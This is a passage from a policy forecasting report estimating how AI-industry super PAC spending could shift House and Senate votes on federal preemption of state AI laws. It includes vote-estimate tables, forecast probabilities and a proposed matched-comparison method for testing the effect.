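Votes moved = selection + conversion + threat

The next table applies it to Leading the Future's money and an ordinary contested House bill. Each figure is a number of House votes.

| Term | Low | Middle | High | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Number of primaries measured, the rest assumed |
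| Conversion | 2 | 5 | 9 | Derived from banking and sugar votes, assumed to hold for AI |
| Threat | 0 | 2 | 4 | High value derived from cryptocurrency votes, the others assumed |
| Total | 2 | 7 | 14 | |

Leading the Future's spending probably changed few votes by changing who won, because it mostly supported likely winners. It spent in 28 primaries, according to the count on Representative Lieu's website. The middle estimate is 0.16 additional votes for preemption (8 × 0.10 × 0.20), based on eight close primaries, a 10-point increase from the spending in the supported candidate's chance of winning each one, and a 20-point gap between the candidates' chances of voting for preemption. The high estimate is 0.54 votes, based on 12 close primaries, a 15-point increase and a 30-point gap. The general election adds almost nothing, because the network's only competitive race was in South Carolina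 and its candidate lost.

This forecast uses the earlier conversion range of two to nine votes. The amounts of AI money allow a rough check of that range. Suppose 25 House members, the number of primaries the network won, each received $500,000 in support. At the Dodd-Frank study's estimate of 13.9% higher odds per $100,000, that support would nearly double each member's odds of voting the network's way. If each had a 90% chance of doing so without the money, the chance would rise to about 94.5%, and the network would gain about one vote in total. If each started at 50%, it would gain about four votes.

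The high value for threat comes from House Democrats' votes on cryptocurrency. Their support for similar bills rose from 35% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, or about four votes, after Fairshake spent heavily and its opponents lost prominent races. Using four votes assumes that fear of Fairshake caused the whole increase. The true effect could be larger, since some Democrats may already have been afraid when they voted in 2024.

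The three terms are unlikely to all reach their high values on the same bill, so 14 is closer to an upper limit than to a plausible forecast.

### What sets AI apart

The ordinary estimate is too high for a vote on state AI laws, mainly because voters are paying attention and many dislike the industry. Money changed few votes on other prominent issues that divided the parties. For conversion, a middle value of two votes is more realistic than five, and the low value should be zero. The middle value for the threat also falls, from two votes to one, because Leading the Future poses a weaker threat than Fairshake did in 2025. It has just over $20 million left, and none of its opponents clearly lost because of its spending.

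Public First's spending offsets some of the industry's effect. Outside the Bores race, groups favouring AI safety had spent about $9 million by late June 2026, and groups favouring light regulation had spent about $14 million. If influence were proportional to spending, the safety groups would cancel nearly two-thirds of the industry's effect, or two of its roughly three votes. But Public First might accept some forms of national standard, so a fairer estimate is that they would cancel one vote.

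| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Conversion | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Threat | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Public First's money and resentment of the industry | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Net votes moved towards preemption | −4 | 2 | 14 |

The last adjustment is an assumption. The low total is for a vote in which the industry's money gains it no votes, and its opponents' money and voters' anger together lose it four.

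Democratic control changes which bills come to a vote more than how any member responds to money. It also makes the industry's existing allies less useful, because most of the industry's money went to Republicans, who will be in the minority and cannot set committee agendas.

Many Republicans would vote for preemption because the president wants it, which also leaves little for money to change. Wallach described Trump to Stevenson as "at sort of his weakest point", and if more Republicans break with him, their votes will be easier for money or voters to influence.

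Members may see Leading the Future and Fairshake as a single threat because the two share strategists and backers. The cryptocurrency super PACs had about $90 million unspent after the election. At $2 million per primary campaign, Leading the Future could threaten about ten members, while the combined reserves could cover about 55. But Fairshake's donors gave money to influence cryptocurrency laws and might not want to spend it on an AI bill. Fairshake's failure to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio also made it look less dangerous. The high estimate for the effect of threat, four votes, makes some allowance for this combined effect.

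### When the money would decide a vote

If outside spending moves two of 435 House votes, it can change the result only when the side it helps wins by three votes or fewer. A bill that passes 219 to 216 would have failed 217 to 218 without those two votes, but one that passes 220 to 215 would have passed anyway. If spending moves 14 votes, it can change the result when the margin is 27 votes or fewer.

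The three House votes on cryptocurrency had margins of 143, 160 and 186 votes. A party-line vote in the new House would have a margin of about 87. AI money could therefore change the result only on a bill where Democratic defections almost exactly cancel the party's majority.

A few votes matter more in the Senate than in the House, though outside spending probably changes fewer of them. Scaling the House figures to 100 members gives about half a vote changed in the middle case and three in the high case. A safety bill needs four Republicans to end debate, so if six were willing and the industry's threats scared off three, the bill would stop at 59 votes. The industry could do more by helping to keep a bill below 60 votes than by building a majority for its own.

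Most of the Republican Senate candidates AI groups supported in competitive races lost. Few senators therefore owe the industry anything, and any effect on votes would have to come mainly from senators who fear its spending in 2028 or 2030.

### Why the effect could be larger

The sum covers floor votes on a subject that voters notice. A technical amendment could attract much less attention. For example, raising the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 computing operations tenfold could exempt many developers. The draft that preceded the bill ran to 269 pages and required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A bill that long gives lobbyists plenty of details to change. If only one side spent money on such an amendment, the earlier upper limit of 25 votes would be a better guide, and switching that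 many votes could reverse a margin of up to 49.

Outside spending could have an even better chance to influence bills in committee. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, expects many more from the new majority. Committees will have to choose among them, and an industry that can't stop every bill could still help the mildest one advance, which the sum would not include.

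The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of this legislation, looks less friendly to the industry than before. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who is in line to lead it, told reporters he wanted to "rein in Big Tech". Gabe Evans, a Republican member of the committee, lost to Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's AI law. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Bracy that Rutinel might join the committee. The change in the committee is probably the 2026 elections' most important effect on the prospects for AI bills, and AI money was at most a small cause of it.

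The threat of industry spending may grow as the 2028 elections approach. Many of the Democrats who won Trump-leaning House districts in 2026 will face difficult races in a presidential year, and they have more to fear from a few million dollars of advertising than a Democrat in Manhattan does. The industry can also afford to spend far more. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) describes a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms. If investors are right that the new Congress will be costly for these companies, even a $500 million campaign would be cheap by comparison.

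AI groups could also spend that money more effectively. By White's count on election night, cryptocurrency and AI groups had put $92.4 million of their $112 million in general-election money into 16 competitive races. Very little of that came from the two main AI networks, which spent mostly on safe seats. An AI network that copied Fairshake's approach in 2028 would have a better chance of changing who holds a seat, but Fairshake's results show that it could also lose most of the money.

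### Why it could be smaller, or reversed

Members could gain by opposing an industry that voters dislike. If they conclude that AI money hurt Darline Graham in South Carolina, they may avoid the industry's support or vote against its positions to show their independence. If a network mostly attacks Democrats, it could also turn the rest of the party against the bills it supports.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members to be less afraid of industry super PACs after the groups' poor results, and expects AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation to avoid angering Congress or a future Democratic president. If the companies do, Leading the Future might support a compromise rather than attack the members who wrote it, and its spending would then have little effect on that vote.

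House Democrats rejected the June 2026 draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times, when most of the industry's money was still unspent. That suggests the party holds a position that a few million dollars would be unlikely to change. More than 250 state lawmakers had also opposed federal efforts to override their laws, according to an opinion article in Fortune (2026). Members of Congress hear from these state lawmakers regularly and will face some of them in the next primary.

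Outside spending is more likely to have a smaller effect on prominent floor votes than on committee work and amendments. The middle estimate of two votes therefore probably applies to the votes that journalists will cover most.

### Four questions to settle

A forecast is easier to check if it states in advance what would make it right or wrong, so the answers to these questions will come from the House Clerk's public record of roll calls and the text of bills and laws.

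| Question | Counts as yes if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will the House hold a roll-call vote on overriding state AI laws by 31 December 2028? | Members vote on a bill or amendment that would stop states from enforcing at least some AI laws stricter than the federal rule. A vote on a larger package, such as the defence bill, doesn't count. | 60% |
| Will members backed by Leading the Future support the override more than similar members of their party? | On the first such vote, their share of yes votes is at least 10 points higher than that of matched members with no AI money. | 40%, if there is a vote |
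| Will that vote be close enough for AI money to have decided it? | The margin is 27 votes or fewer. | 15%, if there is a vote |
| Will ceiling preemption become law by 3 January 2029? | A federal statute expressly bars states from enforcing stricter safety or disclosure rules on developers of the largest AI models. Executive orders and court rulings don't count. | 20% |

A House vote on overriding state AI laws is more likely than not because any serious federal AI bill has to deal with those laws, and even a narrow override would count toward this forecast. But Democratic leaders may write a bill that leaves all stricter state laws alone, as Trahan's November outline would. Fortune reports that the White House has discussed pairing preemption with other priorities, so the override could end up in a larger package without a separate vote.

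The 40% figure accounts for the chance that each party votes together, which would leave no gap to measure. If the vote splits a party, influence and any remaining effect of donors backing legislators who already agree with them might together produce a gap of about 12 points, making a gap of at least 10 points slightly more likely than not.

Money would rarely decide the result, even when the margin was 27 votes or fewer. If margins in that range were equally likely, money that moved two votes would decide the outcome about 1% of the time. The chance that it moves many more votes raises this to perhaps 2 or 3%.

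Ceiling preemption, a federal bar on stricter state rules, depends mostly on a bargain between Democrats and President Trump. A federal law on the largest AI models has perhaps a 45% chance of passing by January 2029. Trump would probably ask for an override of state laws in return for signing it, and Democrats could refuse or offer a narrow one. If a law that passes has a 45% chance of barring stricter state rules on the developers of those models, the overall chance of ceiling preemption is about 20%. Removing all AI money from politics might change that by one or two percentage points, since the president's position and the size of the Democratic majority matter far more.

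These probabilities are judgements, and readers who disagree can change any figure and recalculate. For example, a reader who thinks Trump would veto any federal safety law might cut the first 45% to 25%, which would lower the chance of ceiling preemption to about 11%.

### What other forecasters expected

Most published forecasts have given federal action on AI a low probability, and in the ones that have settled, the action did not happen. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave a 3% chance that the Senate would pass a moratorium on state AI laws through the 2025 budget bill, and the Senate removed the moratorium. The RAND Forecasting Initiative recorded a 1% chance that the federal government would enact substantive AI regulation before 2026, and the government did not enact any.

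Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. According to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a contract on Kalshi, a real-money exchange, at one point implied a 32% chance that a law restricting AI products would pass by January 2027. *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, on the play-money site Manifold, covers whether federal law will override state AI laws. Narrow overrides and laws that penalise states for regulating AI also count under its rules, so its price should be higher than the probability of full ceiling preemption, which would bar all stricter state rules. Both markets will probably settle as no unless Congress adds an AI provision to a year-end bill.

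Neither market covers the new Congress. The closest is Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*, about California's law on transparency for the largest AI models. It stood at 50%, but hardly anyone had traded on it, so the price is almost no evidence of what informed people expect. Its criteria are still useful because they require a statute that displaces major provisions of a named state law.

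Expert forecasts differ widely. Before the midterms, LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* concluded that preemption efforts would most likely fail, because a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and a deal acceptable to many opposing groups. The day after the elections, Hashim predicted that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models and overriding state laws more narrowly.

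That seems too fast. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate in September but that the path forward was slow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that month that Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. The elections removed some of the obstacles, but the Senate threshold and the veto remain. A 15% chance that both chambers pass such a bill by the end of June 2027 is more reasonable. Smith takes a middle position, expecting that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but may bring a federal standard.

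History is a reason not to put the chance of preemption much lower. Congress has decided many times whether to override state laws on new technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). When it did override them, one of its main goals was to keep conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry, and AI companies now argue for preemption on the same grounds. But this history doesn't show how often Congress acted within two years of a party first proposing preemption.

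### Testing the first contested vote

The first House vote that splits a party on state AI laws will provide the first real evidence about AI money and votes. An analyst should decide what to compare before the vote, because patterns are easy to find afterwards. A separate vote on an amendment to add or remove the override of state laws would be better evidence than the vote on final passage, when members are also judging the rest of the bill.

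The main group would be members whom Leading the Future spent at least $100,000 to support. The analyst would match each of them with two members of the same party who received no AI money and had a similar ideology score, previous vote share and record on state AI laws. For new members, the record would have to come from a state legislature or from statements they made before the first advertisement ran.

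If an analyst matches 25 backed members with 50 others, and about half of them vote yes, chance alone would give the difference in the groups' yes rates a standard error of about 12 percentage points. If the spending converted two of the 25, the gap would be 8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. If it converted nine, the gap would be 36 points and hard to miss. An analysis of a single roll call can therefore rule out a large effect but can't confirm a small one.

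| Gap between backed and matched members | What to do with the estimate of conversion |
|---|---|
| 25 points or more | Raise the middle value from two votes to about five, since friendly giving could explain part of the gap |
| 5 to 25 points | Leave it at about two |
| −5 to 5 points | Lower the middle value to one and the high value from nine to about six |
| Below −5 points | Lower the middle value to zero and take a backlash more seriously |

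Repeating the comparison on an unrelated vote, such as a labour bill, would test the matching. If backed members were also 25 points more likely to side with business on that vote, they were probably more pro-business to begin with. Members backed by Public First provide a second test, because they should be less likely than their own matches to support the override. If members backed by either network were more likely than their matches to support it, the networks' demands probably aren't the reason.

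The analyst should repeat the comparison without the 15 candidates whom both Fairshake's and Leading the Future's Republican arms supported. That might leave only about ten backed members, however, and raise the standard error to about 19 points. The Democratic group may be just as small. Ritchie Torres, the Democrat with the most support from pro-AI groups, is also hard to classify, because White's total of $2.8 million for him combines cryptocurrency and AI money.

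The effect of threats will be harder to detect. If 100 House members had reason to fear a primary challenge and the threat moved four of them, the group's support for the override would rise by 4 percentage points. Comparing them with 200 safer members on a single vote would give a standard error of about 6 points, larger than the effect itself. The dates when members join or abandon AI bills would provide more evidence, especially if several vulnerable members withdraw their support soon after Leading the Future announces a large 2028 budget.

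A near-unanimous vote, or one on which fewer than about 20 members of a party break with their colleagues, would not change the estimates. More roll calls would improve them, but by less than the same number of independent votes would, because the same members would vote each time.

### What state legislatures could show sooner

Most state legislatures meet in the first half of the year, so many will have voted on AI bills before Congress does. Democrats gained governorships and legislative chambers in November, and the lawyer David Stauss told Bracy that stalled AI bills could be reconsidered. Several Republican states have also passed AI laws. A researcher could collect dozens of state votes by the summer of 2027, including some in which members of the same party will vote differently.

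Meta's super PACs spent on state elections, so the researcher could apply the same matched comparison to the state legislators they backed. If those legislators were no more likely than their matches to oppose AI rules across 30 or 40 votes in several states, the estimate for Congress should fall. If they were much more likely to, that would raise the estimate by a smaller amount, because a few hundred thousand dollars has more effect in a state race than in a House race, and state legislators usually get less press attention.

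Pressure from Washington complicates the comparison. Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Bracy reports that the administration helped kill bills in Utah and Florida. A state bill may therefore fail in 2027 because legislators fear a lawsuit or the president, rather than a super PAC.

The order's exceptions offer a way to separate the effect of election money from that of federal pressure. The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centre permits and government purchasing, according to State of AI, an annual report on the industry. If legislators backed by technology money also oppose child safety rules for chatbots more than their matched colleagues do, federal pressure is a less likely explanation. If the two groups differ only on bills that the task force could challenge, the money may have had little to do with the difference.

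Utah is worth following closely because Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race there after defying the president and the AI industry. If he introduces another AI transparency bill in 2027, his Republican colleagues will have to weigh the president's wishes and the industry's money against his example.
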